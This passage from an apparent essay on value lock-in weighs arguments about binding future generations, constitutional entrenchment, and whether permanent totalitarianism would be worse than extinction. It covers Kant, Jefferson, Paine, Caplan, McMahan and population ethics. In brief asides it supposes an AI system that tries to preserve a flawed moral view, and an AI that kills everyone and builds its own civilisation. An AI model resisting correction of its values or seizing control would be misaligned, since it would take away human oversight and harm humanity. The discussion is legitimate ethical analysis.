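These points weaken the case for waiting, but they are equally good reasons to doubt present values, so they also weaken the case for locking those values in as a precaution. A slave-owner in 1750 who feared moral decline could have argued for making slavery permanent on the same grounds. A free society that adopts worse values may abandon them later, while a society that has locked in bad values is stuck with them. So it seems better to stay open, unless there is a particular reason to expect that worse values would otherwise get locked in. MacAskill makes a similar point about the values that developers give to AI systems. A system with a somewhat flawed method of moral reasoning may correct its mistakes, but one with a somewhat flawed moral view is more likely to try to preserve it.

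### Whether one generation may bind the rest

Some people object to lock-in because they believe no generation has the right to decide permanently for all later ones, even if it decides well.

In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant argues that a body of clergymen may not bind itself by oath to an unalterable set of doctrines for all time. Such a contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it. Kant calls it "a crime against human nature" for one age to prevent the next from extending and correcting its knowledge, because such progress is what human beings are meant for. He tests a law by asking whether a people could impose it on itself. A people could accept a fixed religious order for a short, specified period while it looked for a better one, if everyone remained free to publish criticisms, but it could not accept an order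 that nobody was allowed to question in public, even for a single lifetime. Kant therefore objects to the ban on criticism at least as much as to how long the order lasts.

Thomas Jefferson, later the third US president, reached a similar conclusion from ideas about property. His letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living have the right to use it and take its produce but do not own it outright. If a man could charge his debts to his land for ever, he could consume several generations' worth of its produce in one lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thinks the same is true of a whole generation. A country's law can make an heir pay a dead man's debts, but no such law governs two successive generations, which he compares to two independent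 nations.

Jefferson uses the French naturalist Buffon's table of ages at death to work out how long a generation's decisions remain valid. According to the table, half of the people over 21 who are alive at any moment will be dead within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounds this up and concludes that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing it any longer is an act of force. He thinks a power of repeal would not work as well, because the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. A law can therefore survive even though most people would like to be rid of it.

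People now live longer, so a modern table would give a longer term. MacAskill notes that Jefferson's argument would not apply if the present generation were immortal. He suspects that over long enough periods we should treat the later stages of one person's life as if they belonged to a different person. Otherwise, a population that never died could bind itself forever.

In *The Rights of Man*, Paine replies to the politician Edmund Burke, who had relied on the English Parliament's declaration, a century earlier, that the people submitted themselves and their descendants to William and Mary for ever. Paine calls the presumption of "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He argues that no generation owns the generations that follow, just as nobody owns another person. But he thinks old laws can remain in force, because he takes the living to have consented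 to a law if they could repeal it and choose not to. He objects only to clauses that claim to rule out repeal. Paine could therefore accept a two-century-old constitution as long as people were really able to change it, whereas Jefferson would want them to adopt it again every 19 years.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argues that Jefferson's version would work badly. He warns that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age. Each renewal might create new factions, and a failed renewal could leave the country without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the date approached. He adds that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens. Some debts, such as those for repelling a conquest, benefit people not yet born, and fairness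 requires only that a generation not pass on more debts than benefits. He also doubts that any society could do without tacit consent, since the people born into it never expressly agree to majority rule.

These are good reasons to let laws stand until somebody repeals them, but not to make repeal impossible. Madison himself wrote that he would be delighted to see the United States proclaim Jefferson's principle, to curb unjust or unnecessary burdens on later generations, though he had little hope that it would.

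Unlike option value, the appeal to rights can explain why it might be wrong to lock in even values that are certain to be good. But every generation makes choices that later ones can't undo or consent to, such as driving a species extinct or using up a mine, and it is hard to believe that all of these choices violate rights. Kant's version of the argument is easier to defend than Paine's because it identifies a narrower wrong, taking away people's ability to question and improve what they inherit.

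### The defence of entrenchment

Many constitutions deliberately prevent an ordinary majority from changing some rules. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how this can be reconciled with government by consent, and why a minority of citizens should be able to block an amendment to a text that people ratified two centuries ago. Critics call such a text the "dead hand" of the past.

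The usual defence of rules that are hard to change is that people sometimes need protection from themselves. Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* cites the American judge David Brewer, who said that the US Constitution protects "Peter sober from Peter drunk", and the story of Ulysses, whose ropes stopped him from throwing himself into the sea when he heard the sirens. In calm times, most people may value fair trials and freedom of religion but know that they could be tempted to take these away from an unpopular minority during a panic. If the rules are hard to change, the panic may pass before anyone has changed them.

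However, Ulysses bound only himself, and only for part of one voyage, whereas the founders of a constitution bind other people, who may be thinking clearly and simply disagree with them. The comparison gives much more support to rules that slow a decision down, such as a requirement for two votes with an election in between, than to a rule that nobody can ever change. A short panic would probably end before the second vote, but a settled change of opinion would last.

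A better argument for very strong entrenchment is that some rights are the means of correcting mistakes. If a majority can abolish elections or close the opposition's newspapers, a single generation can deprive all later ones of the power to change course. Entrenching these rights restricts the living but leaves later generations with more choices. Kant's argument seems to allow this, because a permanent freedom to criticise doesn't stop anybody from correcting anything. His position seems better here than Paine's, which rules out such entrenchment by insisting that every generation must be free to act for itself "in all cases". Even so, a permanent safeguard against tyranny is itself a form of lock-in, and founders can get the details wrong. If they guarantee the vote to all citizens for ever but count only men as citizens, later generations will need some way to amend the guarantee.

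MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first agreements were temporary. MacAskill admits that people might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever a renewal was due, which is similar to Madison's worry about factions.

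A temporary arrangement can also become permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines a world government whose leaders can entrench themselves for only 10 years, but who use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He hopes the same process could support reflection. For instance, a one-month global convention might decide it needed more time and adopt a constitution for one year only. Jacob Watts, in a comment on the post, objects that a series of ever longer constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in. That presumably depends on whether people can still refuse to renew the constitution when each one expires.

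### When the option belongs to somebody else

In Fisher and Hanemann's model, the planner who learns something is also the one who makes the decision. Under a dictatorship, the people who learn that something is wrong may have no power to change it. Suppose that in the constitution example, waiting gives the public a 90% chance of identifying the right constitution, but the rulers follow the public's advice only with probability u. Otherwise they impose A, which is right 60% of the time. Waiting is then worth

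90u + 60(1 − u) − 10 = 50 + 30u

Waiting is worth more than the 60 from fixing A now only if u, the chance that the rulers will listen, is above one third. If that chance is 10%, waiting is worth 53, and most of the option value is lost even though the public has learned just as much.

There are reasons to expect u to be low. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. Better arguments may not help much either, since an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may have no effect on them today. They compare the difficulty to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A world dictator's power to change any law tomorrow is therefore of little use to the dictator's subjects.

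This weakens one argument for making human survival the first priority, which is that survivors can always decide later what to do with the future. The argument is strong if the survivors are free, but hardly any of them will be able to make that decision if they live under a stable tyranny.

Option value alone also cannot determine whether a permanent tyranny is better or worse than extinction, since both close off almost all of humanity's options. Extinction leaves no one to make choices, and a perfectly stable tyranny leaves billions of people unable to change the regime. On the earlier scale, where a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the mediocre permanent world (10) is better than extinction and the harsh tyranny (−20) is worse. All three outcomes rule out the free future equally, so this ranking depends entirely on what life is like under the regime.

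A tyranny that might end does preserve an option that extinction destroys, but the option may not be worth much. If the regime worth −20 has a 1% chance of giving way almost at once to the free future, its expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−20) = −18.8

which is still far worse than extinction on these numbers. The chance of escape would have to be above one in six before the regime became the better of the two.

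## Whether permanent totalitarianism would be worse than extinction

The best-known suggestion that a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction is a single sentence near the end of Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The sentence comes in a discussion of why people play down social disasters. One reason is that nobody can estimate the risk as precisely as that of an asteroid strike. Caplan thinks this is a poor excuse, since a scientist would probably lose more by losing the "creative spark" than by losing one point of IQ, even though IQ is much easier to measure. Another reason is that most people would survive. Even in Cambodia, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime,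 75% of the population survived three years of Khmer Rouge rule.

Caplan replies that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He gives no argument for this, but writes that it is hard to read Orwell without wondering about it. He ends the chapter with a long quotation from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the interrogator promises "a world of fear and treachery and torment" that will become more merciless with time and will have no art, no science and no love except for Big Brother.

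That speech describes what a torturer in a novel hopes to achieve, but much of Caplan's own chapter suggests that a regime built to last might look different. He says the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants, and over time their leaders cared less about that and more about keeping control. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan also thinks the drugs and genetic engineering that could make a regime permanent might make its subjects so docile that it had little need for violence. The most murderous regimes could not last forever anyway. Cambodia lost a quarter of its population in three years, or about 9% a year, which is faster than births could replace in any society. A permanent regime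 would have to keep its subjects alive, although it could still make them miserable.

The argument that Caplan leaves out starts from the premise that an empty world has zero value. If life under a regime contains more bad than good overall, each new generation pushes the total further below zero, and if the regime never ends, no better age follows to make up for it. Extinction kills everyone alive at the time, but that harm falls on one generation, while an endless tyranny would have unlimited victims. People can question whether life would be that bad, and whether it makes sense to compare any kind of life with an empty world.

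### Red or dead

Philosophers argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, when the slogans were "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, describes the position the German philosopher Karl Jaspers took in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). Jaspers considered totalitarian rule and the atomic bomb equally dangerous. He rejected surrendering to totalitarianism to escape the bomb, because the world would then get rid of the bomb "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life". He thought that people without freedom merely stay alive, and that people may risk any life, even all life, for a life worth living.

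This appeals to the old idea of dying for a cause, which works badly if everyone dies. Bousquet reports a similar objection from Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics who was strongly influenced by Jaspers's book. A person who dies in battle for their country's freedom gives their death meaning because others survive to enjoy that freedom and remember the sacrifice. A nuclear war that destroyed whole societies would leave nobody to do either.

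Bertrand Russell became the best-known defender of the opposite choice. According to a February 1958 news report quoted in Christianity Today, he and the writer Philip Toynbee expected that nuclear disarmament would probably lead to communist domination, but preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. By 1962, according to The Harvard Crimson, the public saw Russell as "better red than dead" Bertie.

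The American philosopher Sidney Hook opposed this view in a 1962 *Partisan Review* symposium, *The Cold War and the West*. Hook (1962) thought it absurd to say that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror was preventing both. Disarming unilaterally might leave the West "both Red and Dead". He also denied that a nuclear war would certainly end all life. So he never claimed that extinction would be better than communist rule. But he called it a "monstrous doctrine" that right and wrong lose their meaning unless somebody is sure to survive. That would be like permitting any cruelty in the rush for the lifeboats once everyone on board seemed certain to drown. He also thought that if people were willing to live under any tyranny to avoid a horrible death, those who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected it of them.

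Hook's argument gives people a reason not to do terrible things in order to survive, but it does not explain why an empty world would be better than one under tyranny. He did see that surrender might be very hard to undo. The resistance to Hitler could count on countries that were still free or hostile to him. Hook pointed out that a communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters. People would then hand the fighters over for the same reason they had disarmed.

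Arendt (1962), the political theorist whose account of totalitarianism Jaspers had drawn on, rejected both slogans in the same issue. She wrote that risking one's own life for the freedom of one's country and its descendants is very different from risking the existence of the human species. She traced "better dead than red" to the ancient belief, which she thought nobody still held, that slaves are not human and that someone who loses their freedom has therefore lost their human nature. She thought the reverse slogan was no better, because it amounted to signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it.

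Arendt also noticed that each side privately imagined a milder version of the outcome it said it would accept. People who said "better dead than red" thought that losses might be lower than predicted and that civilisation would survive, while those who said "better red than dead" thought that slavery would not be so bad and that freedom would not vanish. If she was right, few people in the debate were comparing the end of humanity with the permanent end of freedom. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* dismissed both slogans and considered it pointless to choose in advance while so many other options remained.

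A British Gallup poll taken during the Berlin crisis asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time reported that 31% chose red, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer what the magazine called a loaded question. White's *Seeing Red*, a paper on Cold War opinion, reports that when Gallup asked Americans in the 1960s to choose between fighting an all-out nuclear war and living under communist rule, 80% chose to fight and 6% chose communism. The two groups may have imagined different wars, since only 3% of the British thought they had a good chance of surviving a nuclear war. Neither question mentioned human extinction or a regime that could never fall, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would rank those two outcomes.

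### McMahan's case for survival

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination, as part of a case for giving up nuclear weapons even if that made domination somewhat more likely. For people already alive, his main reason is that most of them would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as he thought most people in the Soviet bloc did. Anyone who didn't could still choose to die, whereas a nuclear war would take the choice away from people who wanted to live. He therefore thinks people who care about liberty should prefer domination to destruction.

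This is a good reply to someone who would rather die than live under an ordinary dictatorship, but it assumes a way out that might not exist under a permanent one. A regime that watched its subjects closely enough could prevent suicide. Miserable people might stop having children, which would eventually end the regime, but Caplan imagines a technologically advanced state that breeds loyal citizens in test tubes and raises them itself.

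McMahan next considers later generations. Some defenders of nuclear deterrence argued that people could risk extinction on their descendants' behalf. If humanity died out, those descendants would lose nothing, because they would never exist. If they did exist, they would have an interest in not living under Soviet rule. On this reasoning, concern for future people is a reason to prevent tyranny but not extinction.

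McMahan answers with an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, now called the non-identity problem. A Soviet takeover would affect daily life everywhere. Different people would meet and marry, and even couples who would have married anyway would conceive at different times, from different eggs and sperm, and so have different children. Eventually nobody alive would have existed without the takeover. If these people's lives were worth living, they could not say that the takeover had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

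The reason to spare later generations from Soviet rule must be mostly impersonal, since for the most part that rule wouldn't be worse for them. A world with freer and happier people is better, whoever they are. But anyone who accepts impersonal reasons must also consider the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. McMahan thinks it is clearly more important, from this point of view, that future people exist with lives worth living than that they avoid Soviet rule, especially since that rule "could not be expected to last forever".

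His conclusion therefore depends on two conditions, that lives under the regime are worth living and that the regime will end. If only the second fails, most of the argument still holds. A permanent regime loses the good that a free world would have produced, but extinction loses that good and the worthwhile lives under the regime as well. If only the first fails, the misery has to be weighed against the better future that follows. If both fail, there is nothing good to weigh against the misery. The regime's founders also can't use the non-identity problem as a defence. McMahan holds that creating a person whose life is worse than no life at all harms that person, so each miserable subject could complain of having been born into the regime.

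McMahan has two further reasons for wanting humanity to continue. People now alive rely on later generations to carry on their projects, and much of what they do would lose its meaning if nobody followed them. The continued development of human culture may also be valuable for its own sake. A permanent tyranny, like extinction, could take away much of this. If the regime in Orwell's novel abolished art and science and rewrote the past, humanity would survive, but it would not be continuing anything that earlier generations cared about.

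### The break-even point

A simple calculation shows how long a tyranny could last before extinction would have been the better outcome. Suppose that the tyranny costs b units of value a year, measured from zero, and lasts for T years. A good future worth g units a year then follows, and humanity has L years in all. The whole period is worth

g(L − T) − bT

Extinction is worth zero, so the tyranny beats extinction only if g(L − T) is greater than bT. Rearranging gives

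T < gL/(b + g)

Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, all of them good except those spent under tyranny. If a year of tyranny does as much harm as a good year does good, tyranny would have to last more than 500,000 years to make that future worse than extinction. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 100,000 years. At 99 times, it is 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history. By this measure, no past tyranny came close to being worse than extinction.

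These limits assume that a good future is certain to follow the regime. If the chance is only q, and humanity otherwise dies out when the regime falls, qg replaces g in the formula. With q at 10%, the limit drops from 500,000 years to about 91,000 when b is 1, and from 100,000 to about 11,000 when b is 9. Caplan gives a reason to think q might be low. People in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and he thinks this partly explains why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such states may therefore miss a disaster that a freer society would see coming, although Caplan adds that they can be better equipped to handle the disasters they take seriously.

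If the tyranny is permanent, T equals L and no good future follows, so the total is −bL. If b is positive, however small, this is worse than extinction. If b is negative, meaning that a year under the regime contains even slightly more good than bad, permanent tyranny is better than extinction.

The sign of b can be difficult to work out because b combines the value of the lives of everyone under the regime. If nine in ten people have lives worth 1 unit a year and the tenth lives in a labour camp, the sign depends on how bad life in the camp is. If it is worth −5, the ten lives add up to 4, and the regime is better than extinction. If it is worth −10, they add up to −1, and the regime is worse. Most people have lives worth living in both cases, so McMahan's observation that most people in the Soviet bloc found their lives worth living isn't enough to determine the sign.

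### Which lives count

The break-even formula relies on the total view, according to which the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. In population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people or different numbers of people, philosophers have proposed several alternatives that rank tyranny and extinction differently.

On a critical-level view, creating a person makes the world better only if that person's life is above some positive level of wellbeing. Suppose the level is 3. A drab but tolerable life worth 2 then counts as −1, and a permanent regime full of such lives is worse than extinction, even though all its subjects are glad to be alive. This view is appealing because it avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living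 is better than any finite population of people with excellent lives. But it also implies that an empty planet would be better than a world of people who want to go on living, which seems harsh.

McMahan suggests a different way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He treats the quality of lives and their number as separate values. Extra lives worth living add some value, but once quality falls below a certain threshold, no number of them can make up for a further fall. Suppose a free society whose people have lives worth 10 dies out after 10,000 years, while an equally large society under a mild tyranny has lives worth 2 and lasts a million years. The total view favours the tyranny by twenty to one. McMahan's view favours the free society if 2 is below the threshold, but it still ranks the tyranny above immediate extinction.

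Many people are drawn to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. They usually add an asymmetry: it is wrong to create a person who will be miserable, but there is no moral reason to create a person merely because they would be happy. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of future generations is not a further loss. A permanent tyranny with miserable subjects is then much worse than extinction, because each subject's misery counts against it.

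A temporary tyranny also becomes worse than extinction surprisingly quickly. A good future after the regime's fall mostly benefits people who would otherwise never exist, so on this view it can't compensate for the misery. Only good years in the lives of people alive at the start can do that. If those people have 40 years left to live and b and g are both 1, replacing L with 40 in the formula shows that the tyranny can last 20 years before it is worse than extinction, compared with 500,000 on the total view. Counting the miserable lives that begin and end under the regime can only shorten that limit.

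McMahan argues against the asymmetry. If it is wrong to create a miserable person because doing so harms that person, then creating a happy person must benefit them. And if there is a moral reason to benefit people, there is a reason to create happy people. A defender of the asymmetry could reply that nobody is worse off when a happy person is never born, and that an act can't be wrong unless it is bad for someone. McMahan calls this principle the Complainant Requirement, and tests it on a policy that slightly benefits people today but permanently lowers the quality of later lives, which remain worth living. The policy also changes who is born, so it makes no later person worse off. The principle therefore implies that the policy can't be wrong, which McMahan takes as a reason to reject the principle.

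A mild permanent tyranny is a case of the same kind. Once the people who remember freedom have died, none of its subjects would have existed without it, so under the principle they have no complaint against whoever let it take power. The principle seems to give far too little weight to the mild case, while it ranks the miserable case as worse than extinction almost at once. The subjects do still have a complaint against their current rulers, who could make these same people better off by freeing them now.

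Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Suppose a year under some regime contains 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. With equal weights, the year is worth 2. If suffering counts 4 times as much, the low end of the range MacAskill has suggested, the year is worth −1, and at 10 times as much it is worth −7. On the most extreme version, no amount of happiness can make up for serious suffering, so any future that contains it, even a free one, is worse than an empty world. The asymmetry has a similar problem, because even a very good society would contain some miserable people, and its happy people would not count in its favour. Views like these support Caplan's suggestion, but only because they rank many futures, tyranny among them, as worse than extinction.

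The table shows how three futures compare with immediate extinction on each view. It covers only people who would be born later, and assumes the critical level is above the drab lives and below those in the good future.

| View | Drab but worthwhile lives for ever | Misery for ever | 1,000 years of misery, then a good million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Better | Worse | Better unless the misery is extreme |
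| Critical-level | Worse | Worse | Better unless the misery is extreme |
| Person-affecting with the asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Worse | Worse |
| Extreme suffering-focused | Worse if anyone suffers seriously | Worse | Worse |

All four views agree that permanent misery would be worse than extinction, so Caplan's suggestion is well supported if "totalitarianism" means what the interrogator describes. The views disagree about nearly every other case, including the drab regime, which may be the kind more likely to last.

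### Terror and contentment

In *Brave New World* (1932), Huxley imagined a state that makes its citizens content by breeding, training and drugging them. They lack most of what people in free societies value, but they rarely suffer and don't want to rebel. Whether their lives are worth living depends on what makes a life go well. They live well if all that matters is pleasant experience or getting what one wants, although satisfying a desire may do a person little good if the state instilled it. If a good life also requires freedom, knowledge, deep attachments and real achievement, their lives are much poorer.

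Poorer lives can still be worth living. A permanent *Brave New World* would be worse than extinction only if the loss of freedom cancelled all the pleasure, friendship and comfort in a contented life. Jaspers came close to this view when he said that people without freedom merely stay alive. Arendt's objection applies here too, since this view comes close to treating unfree people as not really human. It seems more reasonable to say that such a world would waste most of humanity's potential but still be better than extinction.

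Data from the former communist countries offer some evidence about actual lives. Easterlin (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found that as Eastern Europe moved from socialism to capitalism, life satisfaction fell when the economies collapsed in the 1990s and rose when they recovered. By 2005 output averaged about 25% above its early 1990s level, but life satisfaction had typically only returned to its own early 1990s level and was arguably still lower than before the transition. People had become more satisfied with their material living standards and less satisfied with their work, health and family life. *The happiness gap between transition and non-transition countries* similarly reports that people in post-communist countries are less happy on average than people elsewhere, and that this gap has been closing more slowly than the income gap.

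These findings make it hard to believe that ordinary people in the last years of communism found their lives unbearable and were immediately happier when it ended. They fit McMahan's first condition reasonably well. But they can't establish it, because a life-satisfaction scale has no point marking where life stops being worth living, and someone with a low score may still be very glad to be alive. The comparison is also partly between communism and economic collapse, so it does not isolate the effect of freedom. People in a police state may not answer candidly, and people who have never known anything else may expect little.

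A more basic limit is that nobody ran life-satisfaction surveys in Stalin's camps or during the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed 30 million people by the estimate Caplan cites. The regimes Easterlin could study had survived long enough to become less violent, so they are decent evidence about life in that later stage but hardly any about life under totalitarianism at its worst.

A permanent regime might also be cruel without needing to be. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects future world dictators to be more likely than average to have traits such as sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, because of the kind of person who seeks that much power. He thinks they would be more likely than an ordinary person to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. A secure dictator has less reason to terrorise people, but nobody can stop one who enjoys it. In the earlier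 example of the labour camp, a tormented minority was enough to push the total below zero even though most people's lives were tolerable. It would therefore be unwise to assume that all permanent tyrannies would end up like Huxley's.

### If something else takes humanity's place

All the comparisons so far treat extinction as worth zero because they assume nothing of value follows it. But MacAskill's guesses, in his essay for Forethought, imply about a three-in-four chance that another species or aliens would take humanity's place. Preventing human extinction would then more often affect who occupies this part of the cosmos than whether anyone does. If the replacements would do as well as humans on average, MacAskill calculates that preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody replaced humanity.

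He uses this to argue that improving the future deserves more attention relative to ensuring survival. It also changes the comparison with tyranny. Let L now stand for the whole time in which this part of the cosmos can support a civilisation, and let e be the share of a good future's value that replacements would be expected to provide. Extinction is then worth egL instead of zero, and a temporary tyranny beats it only if

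T < (1 − e)gL/(b + g)

With e at 75%, each limit in the earlier examples, as a share of L, falls to a quarter of what it was. A permanent regime beats extinction only if each year under it is worth more than 75% of a year in the good future. A contented dystopia worth 10% of a free world would fall far short. Permanence can therefore make even a fairly pleasant regime worse than extinction, if the regime keeps out others who would have done much better.

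The value of any species that might replace humanity counts against a tyranny, compared with extinction, only if the regime occupies the Earth for nearly all the time that remains, or spreads into space and takes the regions that others would have settled. If humanity lived under a tyranny for a million years and then died out, another species would still have hundreds of millions of years to evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. The tyranny would have delayed the replacements a little, but their value would be almost the same as if humanity had gone extinct at the start.

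The replacements might also build tyrannies of their own. MacAskill's assumption that they would do about as well as humans already allows for this, because it is an average over good and bad outcomes. If the human future is already locked into misery, its outcome is certain to be bad, whereas extinction would leave open how well a later civilisation would do. But the assumption rests mostly on ignorance, since nobody has observed another civilisation. A person who believes that human values are unusually good should expect less from the replacements and set e much lower.

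The comparison also depends on how humanity dies out. A disease that killed only humans would leave other mammals, which might evolve to build a civilisation, while a disaster that sterilised the planet would leave that possibility only to aliens. MacAskill points out that if an AI killed everyone, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, which might leave no room for another species or for aliens. The comparison would then be between a civilisation run by human tyrants and one run by machines, and the value of the second would depend on the machines' goals and on whether they could be happy or suffer.

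## Why totalitarian regimes have ended, and what could make one last

Comparing permanent tyranny with extinction matters in practice only if a tyranny could become permanent, and no totalitarian regime has come close. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Most of Caplan's chapter is about why these regimes ended and whether they had to. If totalitarianism always decays within a few decades, he thinks it probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk. But if the regimes fell through mistakes and bad luck, later rulers could learn from their history and stay in power indefinitely.

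Caplan begins with a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that lists four ways a ruling group can lose power. It can be conquered by a foreign enemy, govern so badly that the masses revolt, allow a strong and discontented middle group to form, or lose its self-confidence and willingness to govern. According to the passage, a ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently, and the deciding factor is the attitude of the rulers themselves. Caplan's reading of history mostly supports this.

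### Defeat and succession

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Caplan argues that nothing else would have removed Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. With a less aggressive foreign policy he would probably have ruled until he died. Caplan also rejects the idea that Hitler's followers pushed him into overreaching, since his generals wanted him to be more cautious.

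A cautious Nazi regime may never have been a real possibility. 80,000 Hours quotes Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who reported in May 1943 that Hitler was certain the Reich would master all of Europe, and that world domination would then be practically assured. A movement with that aim was always likely to unite stronger countries against it. Germany's defeat therefore looks less like bad luck than Caplan suggests, although a totalitarian movement with more modest aims might avoid defeat.

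Stalin and Mao were less expansionist, and both ruled until they died. Their successors changed the regimes. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writing appear. Party members lost heart when their own leaders called Stalin a tyrant. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev ended this public discussion but did not bring back mass murder. As they grew old, they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

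China changed faster. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, reduced the role of ideology in daily life and in effect privatised farming. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan classes it as authoritarian rather than totalitarian from then on.

He thinks both regimes could have prevented this. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, could have considered only hardliners for leader in 1985. Mao could have killed Deng and everyone else he suspected of favouring capitalism. Neither did so, because holding on to power was not their first priority.

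Caplan concludes that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He calls the common Western explanation, that these systems ended because they didn't work, fundamentally incorrect. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

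Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, studied more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016. They found that breakdown was more likely in poor countries and when growth was slow or negative, so regimes in general are not safest when they perform worst. But they also found that regimes with a mixture of democratic and autocratic features broke down more often than full democracies or full autocracies. Perhaps Stalin and Mao had suppressed opposition so completely that their regimes could survive failures that would have toppled weaker ones. It is hard to be sure from two cases, because the worst famines, the worst terror and the original dictator all came at the same time. Caplan acknowledges that there is little evidence, and says the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they basically count as one observation.

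### The totalitarian dilemma

Caplan argues that the regimes softened mainly because their leaders could compare their countries with freer ones, where people were plainly richer and happier. Totalitarian governments restricted contact with foreigners, but news still got in, and senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves. Many of them lost faith in their own system. On this account, economic performance mattered relative to performance abroad.

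A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting the country off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian states have trouble innovating, and without ideas from abroad they progress very slowly. In time, their neighbours may become strong enough to remove the regime at little risk. The totalitarian dilemma is that if a regime stays open, its next leaders may stop believing in it, but if it closes itself off, it may become too weak to survive. Authoritarian governments face only a mild version of this problem, because many provide a decent standard of living and foreign travel does less to demoralise their officials.

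The dilemma disappears if one totalitarian state rules the whole world. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make it more stable, because "Avoid all change" is easier to apply than "avoid all change that might threaten the regime", which requires rulers to predict the effects of each change. Officials might still learn about freer societies from history, which is one reason for a regime like Orwell's to keep rewriting the past.

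A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be almost as stable as a single totalitarian world state. Each state would only have to keep pace with rivals that were also stagnating. If one fell so far behind that another could safely conquer it, the conquest would bring the world closer to a single state. Caplan thinks secession is a greater danger to the rulers, because having more independent countries makes it more likely that one will liberalise and make the others look bad.

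Orwell also thought hostile states would help keep one another in power, since an enemy helps a regime keep its supporters fervent. A single world state would lack this advantage. When Caplan announced his chapter in a post for Econlib (2005), a commenter named Herb Kahler proposed a democratic world government with a carefully planned constitution. Another commenter objected that governments already disregard constitutional limits on their power, and would do so far more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Kahler answered that would-be despots usually justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. Both points seem right. It might be harder for a world government without enemies to turn totalitarian, but it would also be harder to remove once it had.

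North Korea is a difficult case for the dilemma. In 2008 Caplan expected the neighbours of any hermit kingdom to overwhelm it in the long run. In a later interview on the Utilitarian Podcast, he said that North Korea's leaders had shut out almost all external pressure, and that their nuclear arsenal might give the regime "near immortality". He gave an 80% chance that Kim Jong-un would rule until he died. If nuclear weapons let a backward country deter much stronger ones, a regime may be able to close its borders and survive, and one country could remain totalitarian for a very long time in an otherwise free world. That would be terrible for its people, but it would leave most of humanity's future open.

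### Technologies for controlling the succession

Caplan thinks the most dangerous technologies are those that would solve the problem of succession. He expects surveillance to matter much less. The "telescreens" that watch people in Orwell's novel would make dissidents easier to find, but totalitarian regimes were already extremely stable without them, as long as their leaders stayed committed. Better surveillance of the public would also do little to expose secret sceptics inside the party, whom he considers the real threat to these regimes.

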